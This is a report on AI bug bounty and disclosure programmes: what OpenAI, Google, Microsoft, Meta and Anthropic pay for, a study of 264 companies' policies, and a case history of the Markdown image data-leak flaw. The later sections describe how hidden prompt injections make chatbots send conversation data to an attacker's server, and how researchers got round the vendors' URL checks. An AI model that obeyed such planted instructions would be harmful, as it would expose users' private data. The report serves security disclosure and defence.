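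Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams, has had more limited coverage. From 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty for it that was open only to participants in a live hacking event. Other reports may qualify under the company's general award policy.

Meta has run a bug bounty since 2011 and opened its generative AI features to researchers in 2023. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) describes the scope as privacy and security issues in its language models, including the extraction of training data. Across all its products, Meta received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid more than $2.3 million for nearly 600 of them, about 6%.

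One of Meta's AI rewards went to a researcher named Hodkasia, who found a flaw in how Meta AI let users edit their prompts. Meta's servers gave each edited prompt an identifier that an attacker could alter. Meta paid $10,000 and patched the bug, according to PhoneArena's *Meta AI platform is not so secure after all*. It was a conventional web bug that did not require tricking the model.

### Anthropic

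Anthropic paid for jailbreaks before it had a public bounty for security bugs. By mid-2024 it was running a private programme for model safety, but its public channel for security vulnerabilities, a disclosure policy on HackerOne, was unpaid. On 7 May 2026, it closed that channel to new reports and directed researchers to a paid public bounty on the same platform.

Anthropic limits the new bounty to its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, but people can report them to a separate email address. The rules also exclude account takeovers, for which OpenAI now advertises $51,577. The rules give brute-force attacks on other people's accounts as an example, so Anthropic may only want to stop researchers from attacking real users. A researcher who found a bug like Nagli's would be wise to ask Anthropic before testing it.

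The companies also treat new products differently. Anthropic considers anything in beta or research preview "non-core" for the first month, which presumably lowers the reward, while OpenAI has set aside bonus money for people who test newly launched features. If Anthropic responds to a report only by documenting the risk, the researcher may receive $100.

### Where the programmes draw the line

The table compares the public programmes. The row for OpenAI's security bounty reflects its early rules.

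| Programme | Accepts | Excludes | Where other reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in its products and services; prompt problems with a verifiable security impact | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, code that runs inside the sandbox | Model behaviour form, unpaid |
| OpenAI, safety | Reliable hijacking of agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of bans | Jailbreaks, general breaches of content policy | Security bounty for unauthorised access; occasional private programmes for jailbreaks |
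| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive data or steal a model | Jailbreaks, false answers, other content problems | Feedback button in the product |
| Microsoft Copilot | Vulnerabilities of at least moderate severity | System prompt leaks, prompt injection that affects only the attacker, content problems | Microsoft's reporting portal, marked "AI derived harm"; OpenAI for flaws in its models |
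| Meta | Privacy and security issues in Meta AI and its language models | Bugs with no security or privacy risk, social engineering | Other Meta feedback channels |
| Anthropic, security | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Email address for model problems |

None of these programmes would normally pay for a report that a chatbot insulted its user. Such an insult may embarrass the company, but it exposes nobody's data. OpenAI lists rude language as an example of what its safety bounty excludes, Google would want the user to press the feedback button, and Microsoft has a content category for inappropriate language but assigns it no severity.

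tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a post on an individual's blog, argues that the most damaging shortcut in designing a bounty is to put every "AI safety" finding in a single category. A model that uses a slur then ends up beside much more serious problems. The large developers mostly avoid this by asking what an attacker can do to somebody else. However, their exclusions still group a rude answer with a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions, since neither one breaks into anybody's account.

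Suppose a web page contains hidden text, and an assistant that reads the page emails the user's private files to an attacker. This is a vulnerability by almost any definition. Google would pay up to $15,000, before any multiplier, for a report of sensitive data theft from a flagship product. Microsoft would rate the attack Critical if the victim didn't have to click anything. Meta accepts reports of privacy issues in its language models, so this attack should qualify there too.

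At OpenAI, the reward could depend on which team takes the report. The safety bounty explicitly covers this kind of attack but pays at most $7,500, while the security bounty pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for critical vulnerabilities. OpenAI can move a report from one programme to the other, so a researcher has good reason to show exactly what data the attacker obtains, and from which service.

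Anthropic's public rules do not mention prompt injection. The company might treat it as a fault in its code, because the assistant could send files without permission, or as a problem with the model's response, which is out of scope. There is some evidence for the first reading, since Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool. However, it warns that it will probably close these reports as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

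Leaked system prompts are the hardest of these cases to classify. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything, and users often get models to repeat it. Microsoft says that extracting a system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Under its 2023 rules, Google paid for a leak only if the prompt contained sensitive information. That condition seems sensible, since a prompt containing a password could be far more useful to an attacker than one that tells a chatbot to be polite.

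OpenAI's safety bounty accepts outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information. A researcher could argue that a secret system prompt counts as proprietary information, but OpenAI does not list it. 0DIN, an independent bounty program, pays between $500 and $15,000 for flaws in many companies' models, including jailbreaks. But its *Program Scope* marks prompt extraction as not applicable for several of Google's Gemini models and for models from Apple, Cohere and IBM.

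### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Universal jailbreaks work across many questions, so finding one could give an attacker detailed help with an entire dangerous subject. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for them through programmes separate from their public bounties.

In August 2024, Anthropic took applications for an invitation-only bug bounty round with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants tested a safety system that Anthropic had not yet released. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* counted a jailbreak as universal if it made the model answer a set number of specific harmful questions. The round covered cybersecurity as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

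In a second round, which ended on 18 May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered researchers up to $25,000 to defeat a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters based on a written list of the content that Claude should and should not allow. Four days after the round ended, the participants moved to a follow-on programme that tested the filters on a new model, Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's programme is now continuous, and the reward has risen to $35,000. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers can apply at any time, and accepted researchers get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model and filters, along with a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic grades the model's answers for detail and accuracy and pays on a sliding scale, so a jailbreak that produces vague answers earns less. The programme now focuses mainly on biological threats, which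 makes it narrower than the 2024 round.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set a stricter test. It offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single prompt in a new chat to make GPT-5 answer all ten questions about biological and chemical safety without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000.

The next spring, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used only five questions and tested the model only in the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding agent. The main prize was still $25,000. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the biology programme continuous and doubled the reward to $50,000.

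These programmes avoid some of the difficulties that Google described. A fixed set of questions shows whether a jailbreak succeeded, and a prize for the first success removes most arguments over duplicates. But the programmes' scope is very narrow. A jailbreak that produces dangerous advice about self-harm, for example, would not qualify for either company's biology reward.

The programs also limit who can take part. OpenAI invites people from a vetted list and reviews applications that state the applicant's affiliation and experience. Anthropic looks for experienced testers or people who have already shown they can find jailbreaks. Someone who discovers a universal jailbreak by accident has to apply before claiming a reward, or report it without payment. Anthropic said it restricted the 2025 round so that it could give timely feedback on submissions, which is reasonable, since an expert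 has to judge whether an answer about biology is accurate.

The confidentiality terms are harder to fully justify. Anthropic lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not describe the filters or the questions, and they may not publish a jailbreak without express permission, even after Anthropic has resolved it. Anthropic can indefinitely use and publish the data they submit. OpenAI's 2025 and spring 2026 rounds put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement.

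There is a good argument for secrecy while a jailbreak still works, because publishing it would help anyone who wanted to build a weapon. Even an old jailbreak might help someone design a new one. But the secrecy terms also stop other researchers from checking whether a fix works or whether the test was difficult. When OpenAI cut its questions from ten to five, for instance, outsiders couldn't tell whether the challenge had become easier.

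### What a bounty adds to an email

The most obvious gain from bug bounties is money. A researcher who found a bug like Nagli's today could reasonably expect thousands of dollars, and would know roughly how much before starting.

Written rules also help by telling people which accounts they can test and what evidence to send. Preamble had no published scope to consult when it reported prompt injection in 2022.

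Bounties also come with legal promises. OpenAI extended safe harbour to research on model problems, even though it would not pay for reports of them. Meta goes further and waives any terms of service that conflict with its bounty rules. If a third party sues a researcher who followed those rules, Meta will make it known that it authorised the work. These promises depend on the company's judgement. Anthropic, for example, decides at its sole discretion whether a researcher acted in good faith.

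A platform keeps a dated record of each report and its status, but the public usually sees little of it. Some of that is changing. OpenAI says it will list its public CVEs on a web page and credit researchers who want it. Google announced in *Expanding Transparency* that it will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, after waiting at least 30 days from the fix and a week from the reward. Because Google will publish these reports only after a fix, the policy will not reveal serious problems that it leaves open.

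In return, researchers have to deal with more procedure. Nagli and Preamble emailed OpenAI directly, but OpenAI's early bounty rules required researchers to use the Bugcrowd programme for all communication about a vulnerability. Meta tells researchers not to contact its staff through other channels. A contractor who first checks a report may know less about the product than the engineer who built it, and the researcher has to persuade the contractor that the report is in scope before anyone can start on a fix.

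Scope rules can also exclude a real vulnerability that the company has not fixed. Microsoft usually does not pay for a type of vulnerability if it is already investigating a broad mitigation, and Anthropic takes a similar approach to the Claude Code permission prompt. This makes sense for the company because it avoids paying repeatedly for the same problem, but researchers have to do the work without knowing whether the company has already started on a fix.

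Confidentiality rules vary more than scope rules. Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose even the existence of a vulnerability until it gives written permission, and its rules set no deadline for doing so. Google, whose motto is "we buy bugs, not silence", requires researchers who want a reward to allow time for a fix, but it does not try to control what they publish afterwards.

Payment has attracted many more reports, and AI tools have made reports much easier to write. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its bounty for open-source software because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Anthropic requires a working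 demonstration with every submission and may close false or purely theoretical AI-written reports as "not applicable".

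## How many AI companies accept such reports at all?

About two in three AI companies had a public way to report a vulnerability in 2025, but fewer than one in five mentioned AI in their reporting rules. Both figures come from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of 264 companies.

### How the study worked

To choose companies, Piao and colleagues started from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes in nine AI categories, including model providers, coding assistants and machine learning platforms. They did not rely on companies' descriptions of themselves because many companies advertise AI that their products barely use. Gartner's customers use the lists to decide what to buy, so Gartner has a commercial reason to keep them complete. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, Apple and DeepSeek, but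 not companies that only put someone else's chatbot on their website.

The researchers looked for each company's reporting rules in security.txt files, on bounty platforms, through search engines and on company websites. They found documents for 168 companies, ranging from detailed bounty rules to little more than an email address. Documents from 48 companies explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

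To see how the rules had changed, they collected older versions from the Internet Archive and the platforms' change logs, and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025. They also compared the policies with 260 papers from four major security conferences and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in the sample. (The paper gives the number of incidents as 319 in one place.)

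### Who has a channel

The researchers found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), though about a quarter of those had a web page about their security. Of the full sample, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had an unpaid disclosure policy, and 21 companies (8%) offered only a contact address. Ten companies ran private programmes, and only invited researchers could see what these covered.

Piao and colleagues compare the 64% of AI companies that have any channel for reports with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies that run a bounty. This understates the gap, because the 64% includes companies that offer only an email address. Among AI companies, 40% run a bounty. However, the Fortune 100 are among the largest companies in the United States, while many AI companies are start-ups.

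Whether a company has a channel for reports depends a lot on its product. Only 8% of model providers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. Outsiders may find it harder to reach those platforms than a public chatbot, so the missing channels may do less damage than readers would expect from the percentage.

Still, 65% of hackers in a survey by Bugcrowd (2026) said they had chosen not to disclose vulnerabilities because there was no clear way to report them. The survey covered all kinds of software, and Bugcrowd sells reporting programmes, so it benefits from the finding.

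The 48 companies that mentioned AI made up 18% of the sample. They also tended to have better policies. 67% of them offered some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of companies whose policies did not mention AI, and 65% gave a timetable for responding, compared with 31%. This is probably because companies with more developed programmes were more likely to have considered AI.

Only 33 bounties published information about rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty of them paid the same as for other bugs. Nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four paid less. None of the rewards for AI vulnerabilities exceeded the top reward for a conventional one.

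### Which flaws companies accept

Like the main developers' policies, the smaller companies' policies mostly distinguish attacks on data or permissions from complaints about what a model says. The table shows how often the policies put some common types of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
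| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (planting bad training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on very few policies. If one more company accepted reports of hallucinations, the rate would double from 14% to 29%. The percentages also leave out every company that did not mention the flaw. Even if all ten acceptances of prompt injection came from different companies, those companies would make up less than 4% of the sample.

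The paper also gives two different rates for harmful output (45% and 42%) and for hallucination (17% and 14%). The counts support 45% and 14%.

Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws:

- Eight wanted evidence of a greater impact. Asana, which makes project management software, excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact".
- Seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour. The travel site Skyscanner described some problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models".
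- Five excluded problems that people could not reliably reproduce. Meta was one of them.
- Four considered the risk low. GitHub accepted it as a trade-off between security and usability.
- Two, including OpenAI, said they could not fix the problem directly.

A researcher can sometimes overcome the objections about impact and reproducibility with better evidence. Priceline, another travel site, reviews AI reports case by case and pays for problems that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". But more evidence won't help much if the company thinks the model is behaving as it should.

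Piao and colleagues discuss whether AI vulnerabilities need special rules. One view is that they don't, because a leak of private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. On this view, the new element is that people expect AI companies to prevent harmful content, whereas they don't expect a spell-checker to stop correcting the grammar of an abusive letter.

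The opposing view is that reports about models need their own rules and staff, because nobody can patch a model like ordinary code. Google and Microsoft are among the companies that handle the most vulnerability reports, and both have written detailed rules for AI. This is some evidence that general rules stop being enough once a company receives many AI reports, although both also have far more money and staff for writing policies than most companies.

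### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

The study sorts the 264 companies into three profiles. The 46 in the "proactive" profile clarify how to report AI vulnerabilities. Nine of these, including Microsoft, actively encourage such reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, send people who want to report AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.

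The largest group is the 115 companies whose policies don't mention AI vulnerabilities. Such companies may still accept AI reports. Cursor, which makes a code editor, is in this group, but it had patched a vulnerability in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code. Forty-nine of the 115 host their policies on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms include categories for AI vulnerabilities. A researcher can select the right category and still not know whether the company considers the problem in scope.

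The remaining 103 companies are labelled restrictive, which is slightly misleading because only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports. Tripadvisor, for instance, states that attacks on its AI systems are ineligible, and the bank Nubank says that reports about applications built on language models are "temporarily out of scope". The other 96 are the companies with no channel for any kind of vulnerability, and there is no sign that they decided anything about AI in particular.

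The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53 with a stated position on AI, but elsewhere the paper counts only 48 companies that mention AI.

The choice of criteria can also reverse a comparison between two companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 developers ran a public bounty that covered their models, and found that OpenAI did but Anthropic did not. Yet Piao and colleagues placed Anthropic among the nine companies that most encouraged AI reports, and OpenAI in the group that sent them elsewhere. This is probably because Anthropic paid for jailbreaks through a private programme, while OpenAI's public bounty excluded most problems with model behaviour.

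The study's record of policy changes ends in August 2025, so it omits the newer public bounties from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. These bounties affect some of the most widely used products, but including them would barely change percentages based on 264 companies.

More fundamentally, the study measures what companies publish, not how they treat reports. A company with excellent rules might ignore the reports it receives, and one that lists only an email address might fix every reported flaw within a day. The researchers could not examine private bounties or internal testing. They checked at least three sources for each company but may still have missed some reporting channels, though an ordinary researcher would probably have missed those too.

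### How far policies lagged behind research

By 2006, academics were asking whether machine learning could be secure. Piao and colleagues found no mention of AI in a disclosure policy until December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the study explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

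Companies then changed their rules quickly. Seven made AI-related updates in 2023, and at least 20 did in 2024. Those two years account for 70% of the mentions of AI in the policies, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the academic papers.

The study reports a much shorter delay for prompt injection, partly because it found a 2020 note on the subject in Asana's policy. It dates the note to March in one passage and June in another. Both dates are hard to believe because the term "prompt injection" only came into use in September 2022. The researchers may have misdated a later version of the page. Without Asana, the delay is still fairly short, because Google was paying for reports of some prompt injections by October 2023, 17 months after Preamble's first email to OpenAI.

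These dates show when companies put their position in writing. Some may have accepted reports of AI vulnerabilities earlier under their general rules, as Cursor did, or found the same problems through their own testing.

The flaws that companies accept reports about also differ from the AI failures that the public hears about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents in the study, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about them. The 41% probably overstates their share of all AI failures, because the database relies heavily on news coverage. A false claim by a chatbot can easily make the news, while a vulnerability that a company quietly fixes may never become public. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems, but stop short of asking companies to put them in scope.

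### Later counts, and who profits from them

A newer count, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found that 18 of 30 widely used AI agents (60%) had a bug bounty or disclosure programme, compared with 56% of companies in the Edinburgh study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the index counts products rather than companies and includes only prominent ones. But that selection should have favoured products with good security programmes, so 60% is not very impressive.

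The bounty platform HackerOne (2025) announced that valid AI vulnerability reports had risen by 210% in a year, and valid reports of prompt injection by 540%. It also reported that 1,121 programmes had AI in scope, an increase of 270%. However, HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) shows that the 1,121 also included programmes that had received a valid AI report without having AI in scope. The programmes belonged to HackerOne's customers in many industries, including banks and shops, so the figure is weak evidence of how many AI developers accept reports.

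According to the same report, 65% of the increase in AI reports came from security issues and 35% from safety issues. Total rewards for AI reports rose by 339%, which implies the average reward per report rose by roughly 40%.

The next year's figures are hard to reconcile with these. HackerOne (2026) says valid AI reports grew by 222% over two years. If both figures used the same definition, reports more than tripled in the first year and then grew by only about 4% in the second. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that the number of programmes with AI in scope doubled in two years. After a 270% rise in the first year, that number would have had to fall by almost half in the second. HackerOne more likely changed what it counts.

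Large percentages can also come from small numbers. Reports of leaked system prompts grew by 557% over the two years, but a rise from 10 reports to 66 would produce about the same figure. Valid reports of misinformation grew by 455%, so some companies evidently accept reports about false output, even though most policies that mention hallucinations exclude them.

HackerOne profits if companies respond to these figures by buying more of its services, and its 2026 report page shows the figure for AI reports next to a link to its AI testing service. The figures may still be accurate, but HackerOne has little reason to emphasise a slowdown. Synack (2026), which also sells security testing, reported a 120% increase in AI testing assignments on its platform in 2025. This counts tests that customers ordered, so it doesn't show whether they would accept a report from a stranger.

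Even companies that pay for tests often leave the flaws unfixed. Cobalt, another testing company, found that its customers had fixed only 38.4% of the serious vulnerabilities its tests found in AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026). That share had nearly doubled in a year but was still the lowest for any type of product Cobalt tracks. Cobalt attributes this partly to a shortage of staff who understand both AI and security, and to flaws in models that only an outside supplier can fix.

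## What happened when the same flaw was reported to several companies?

Between April 2023 and February 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported nearly the same vulnerability, a Markdown image leak, to Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In this kind of leak, an attacker makes a chatbot display an image whose web address contains the user's private data, and loading the image sends that data to the attacker's server. Anthropic fixed it within 14 days. OpenAI at first declined to fix it, then added a partial defence after about 255 days.

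### How an image can leak a conversation

Chatbots usually write their answers in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and images. The chat app turns the Markdown into a formatted page. If the answer contains an image, the app fetches it from whatever web address the model wrote.

A web address can contain extra text after the name of the file, and the server that receives the request normally keeps a log of the whole address. Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog, explains how an attacker can use this:

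1. The attacker hides instructions in something the chatbot will read, such as a comment on a web page.
2. The user asks the chatbot about the page, and the model follows the hidden instructions.
3. The model writes an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with a summary of the user's conversation.
4. The app tries to load the image, and the attacker reads the summary in the server's log.

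The user does not have to click anything, and the image can be a single transparent pixel.

Nobody knows how to reliably prevent the second step, a prompt injection. The fourth step is ordinary software, so a programmer can stop the app from fetching images from strangers' servers, regardless of what the model writes.

Telling the model not to write such images is much less effective. Google did this in the system prompt for Colab AI, a coding assistant, but Rehberger quickly found a prompt that overrode the instruction, according to Embrace the Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024).

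Roman Samoilenko found the leak in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, a few days before Rehberger found it independently. Rehberger reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. Five days later, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) drew attention to Samoilenko's public description, so attackers could read about the leak within days of Rehberger's report.

### Seven reports of the same leak

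| Product | Reported | Fixed | Days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | 14 | The user must click to see an image |
| Bard (Google) | 19 September 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | Up to 30 | Probably a filter on data in image addresses |
| Vertex AI (Google) | 30 August 2023 | By 19 October 2023 | Up to 50 | The app no longer displays images or links |
| Azure AI Playground (Microsoft) | 24 July 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 51 | The app breaks the notation for images |
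| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | Up to 68 | Images load only from a short list of sites |
| GitHub Copilot Chat (Microsoft) | 25 February 2024 | By 12 June 2024 | Up to 108 | The app no longer displays images |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 9 April 2023 | Partly, in late December 2023 | About 255 | OpenAI's server checks each image address |

Several of the day counts are upper limits because Rehberger learned of the fixes only when the companies told him. Microsoft told him on 15 June that Bing Chat was fixed, but Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, which he wrote almost three years later, dates the fix to May. Google accepted the Vertex AI report in 22 minutes and confirmed the fix in October, after he asked. Embrace the Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* suggests that the fix was probably in place when Google paid him on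 16 September, which would reduce the count from 50 days to about 17.

### Why OpenAI took longest

Rehberger emailed OpenAI two days before it opened its bug bounty. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, he recalls warning the company that plugins, which let ChatGPT read outside web pages, would enable a stranger to trigger the leak remotely. OpenAI replied that displaying Markdown images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Embrace the Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* lists the triage decision as "won't fix".

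He kept producing demonstrations as OpenAI added features. In November 2023 he reported a custom version of ChatGPT, The Thief, that tried to get users to enter their email address and password and sent these to his server. By his account, OpenAI closed that report two days later as "Not Applicable". SecurityWeek reported that he published the method on 12 December. OpenAI's defence appeared about a week later. Publicity may have helped, but OpenAI had also just started letting customers build their own versions of ChatGPT, which gave it another reason to act.

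The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have reduced the risk much sooner. By the end of July 2023, Microsoft and Anthropic had both stopped the automatic leak in their chatbots without solving prompt injection, and OpenAI's defence didn't require solving it either. So the delay was mostly OpenAI's choice, as its reply to Rehberger also indicates.

Fixing the flaw may have been more disruptive for OpenAI than for the other companies. Bing Chat needed images from only a few Microsoft sites, and Vertex AI's users could do without images. Allowing images from only a short list of sites might have broken more in ChatGPT, but OpenAI could still have copied Anthropic and asked users to click before an image loaded.

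The risk also differed between products. Bard could read a user's email and documents, while attackers could reach Azure AI Playground and Vertex AI mainly by getting someone to paste in malicious text. Rehberger rated the leak in those two products as medium severity, which could justify a slower fix. But severity doesn't explain why ChatGPT is at the bottom of the table, because its plugins could read strangers' web pages.

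Later recipients had an advantage too. When Anthropic received its report in July, it could already read about the leak and about Microsoft's remedy.

The results also varied a great deal within one company. In December 2023, Rehberger reported the leak in Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about a user's documents. On 16 April 2024, Willison noted in *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration* that Google had still not addressed it. The product's team contacted Rehberger after he published and had deployed a fix by 19 April, according to Embrace the Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024).

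In August 2024, Rehberger found the leak in Google AI Studio, where he had reported it before. Google's official reporting channel gave him no date for a fix, so he tagged Google's Logan Kilpatrick on X. Embrace the Red's *Google AI Studio* says that Google fixed the leak within 24 hours. Google fixed the flaw in both Vertex AI and Colab AI but rewarded only the Vertex AI report. Because Google's own responses varied this much, the table is not a reliable ranking of companies.

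GitHub took up to 108 days to fix the flaw, even though its owner, Microsoft, had fixed it in Bing Chat the year before. GitHub was already tracking the bug internally when Rehberger reported it, according to Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*.

Nearly all of these dates come from Rehberger, whose 2024 paper collecting such cases, *Trust No AI*, relies heavily on his own blog posts. He had no obvious reason to misstate the dates, and he thanked companies that acted. But he chose which products to test, and companies may have answered him differently from a researcher with no following. Seven reports are also too few to estimate how long companies usually take.

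### What each remedy left open

Bing Chat's remedy was a Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. Researchers can read the list to check what the company has changed. But the list protects users only if an attacker cannot receive data through any site on it.

Google's Bard already had such a list when Rehberger tested it. The list included Google's own domains, and Google lets customers run small programs on one of them. Rehberger wrote a program there that recorded incoming data in a document he controlled. After Google's fix, the list was unchanged and images still appeared, so he guessed in *Hacking Google Bard*, published on Embrace the Red, that Google was filtering data out of image addresses.

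Claude's fix requires the user to click "Show Image". Embrace the Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* called this imperfect but said it stopped the automatic leak. A user expecting a chart may well click without checking where the image comes from.

Vertex AI and GitHub Copilot Chat removed images altogether, which leaves the least room for an attack. Rehberger thought this was probably the best fix for Vertex AI, whose users did not need images. Azure AI Playground got a similar result by inserting a space into the image notation so the app no longer recognised an image, according to Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*.

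ChatGPT's fix was the most complicated. Before loading an image, the web app sent the image's address to an OpenAI server to check whether it was safe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria, and Rehberger could not work them out. He made one image address for each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, and the server approved nine of the 36. Those nine were enough to leak a short word one letter at a time, although the method was slow and a user might notice it.

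The check also ran only in the web app. Embrace the Red warned in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that the iPhone app was still vulnerable to the original attack, and Willison (2023), in a post of the same title, called the solution "half-baked". The Mac app did not get adequate protection until September 2024, about 17 months after the first report. Before then, Rehberger could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made the Mac app continuously send him whatever the user typed (Embrace the Red, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*).

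### How researchers got past ChatGPT's check

ChatGPT had a similar rule, which let it open a link only if the complete address was already in the prompt. This was meant to stop the model from adding private data to the address. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) showed that an attacker could supply several complete addresses, one for each possible answer to a question about the user. The model might open one address if the user was in their twenties and another if they were in their thirties, and the attacker would learn the user's age group from which address was opened.

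Schwartzman reported this to OpenAI through Bugcrowd and was told it was not applicable. He published because he considered the leak severe and thought OpenAI could easily block it for the time being.

A simpler weakness was that the image check trusted some sites where anyone could receive data. In October 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI about several ways around the check. One used a Microsoft domain where customers can rent storage and read a log of every request. An attacker could rent storage there, have ChatGPT load an image from it, and collect the user's data from the log.

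The method still worked in 2025, and it could expose more by then because ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations. Rehberger asked OpenAI for an update several times over a month and got none. He then published a demonstration, without the exact prompt, in Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. The post opened his Month of AI Bugs, a series of daily disclosures in August 2025.

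The security company Tenable independently found another route. ChatGPT's check always approved links to Bing, and Bing's search results use links that redirect to other websites. According to the correspondence log in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged the report on 10 December 2024, the day it arrived, and added another person to the conversation on 3 January. Tenable asked for a status update five times between 12 January and 4 March, and the log records no answer. The problem was still unresolved when Tenable published.

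This evidence is independent of Rehberger, and it suggests he was not simply unlucky or unusually impatient, at least with reports about this check.

OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, which blocked the attacks Rehberger had demonstrated. In January 2026, it explained the new rule in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*. A crawler that collects public web pages, without access to users' conversations, builds an index of addresses. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise it looks for another site or shows the user a warning.

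The rule makes sense because an address the model has just created to hold someone's private data is unlikely to be in the index. OpenAI also said it didn't rely on a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere (the weakness Tenable had found), and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

Rehberger considers the new defence a significant improvement but not a complete solution. An attacker with 36 pages in the index can still assign one to each letter and digit and have ChatGPT load them in order. OpenAI acknowledges this method in its technical paper. Rehberger suggested stopping ChatGPT from loading the same address more than once in a session. He also pointed out that a defence protects only the products whose developers have adopted it.

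In 2026, Ayush Paul got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer letter by letter. Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that came from a search, or that appeared on pages it had already opened. Paul therefore built a website with a chain of links that Claude could follow to spell out a name. Willison reports in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Anthropic paid no bounty because it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetched.

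When a company blocks one way of leaking data, attackers can also switch to another. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* found that Google had restricted leaks through images and ordinary links in its Gemini chatbot, but an attacker could still make Gemini's browsing tool visit a web address containing the user's saved information. Radware's *ZombieAgent* described further ways to take data from ChatGPT and email accounts connected to it.

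### The leak in newer products

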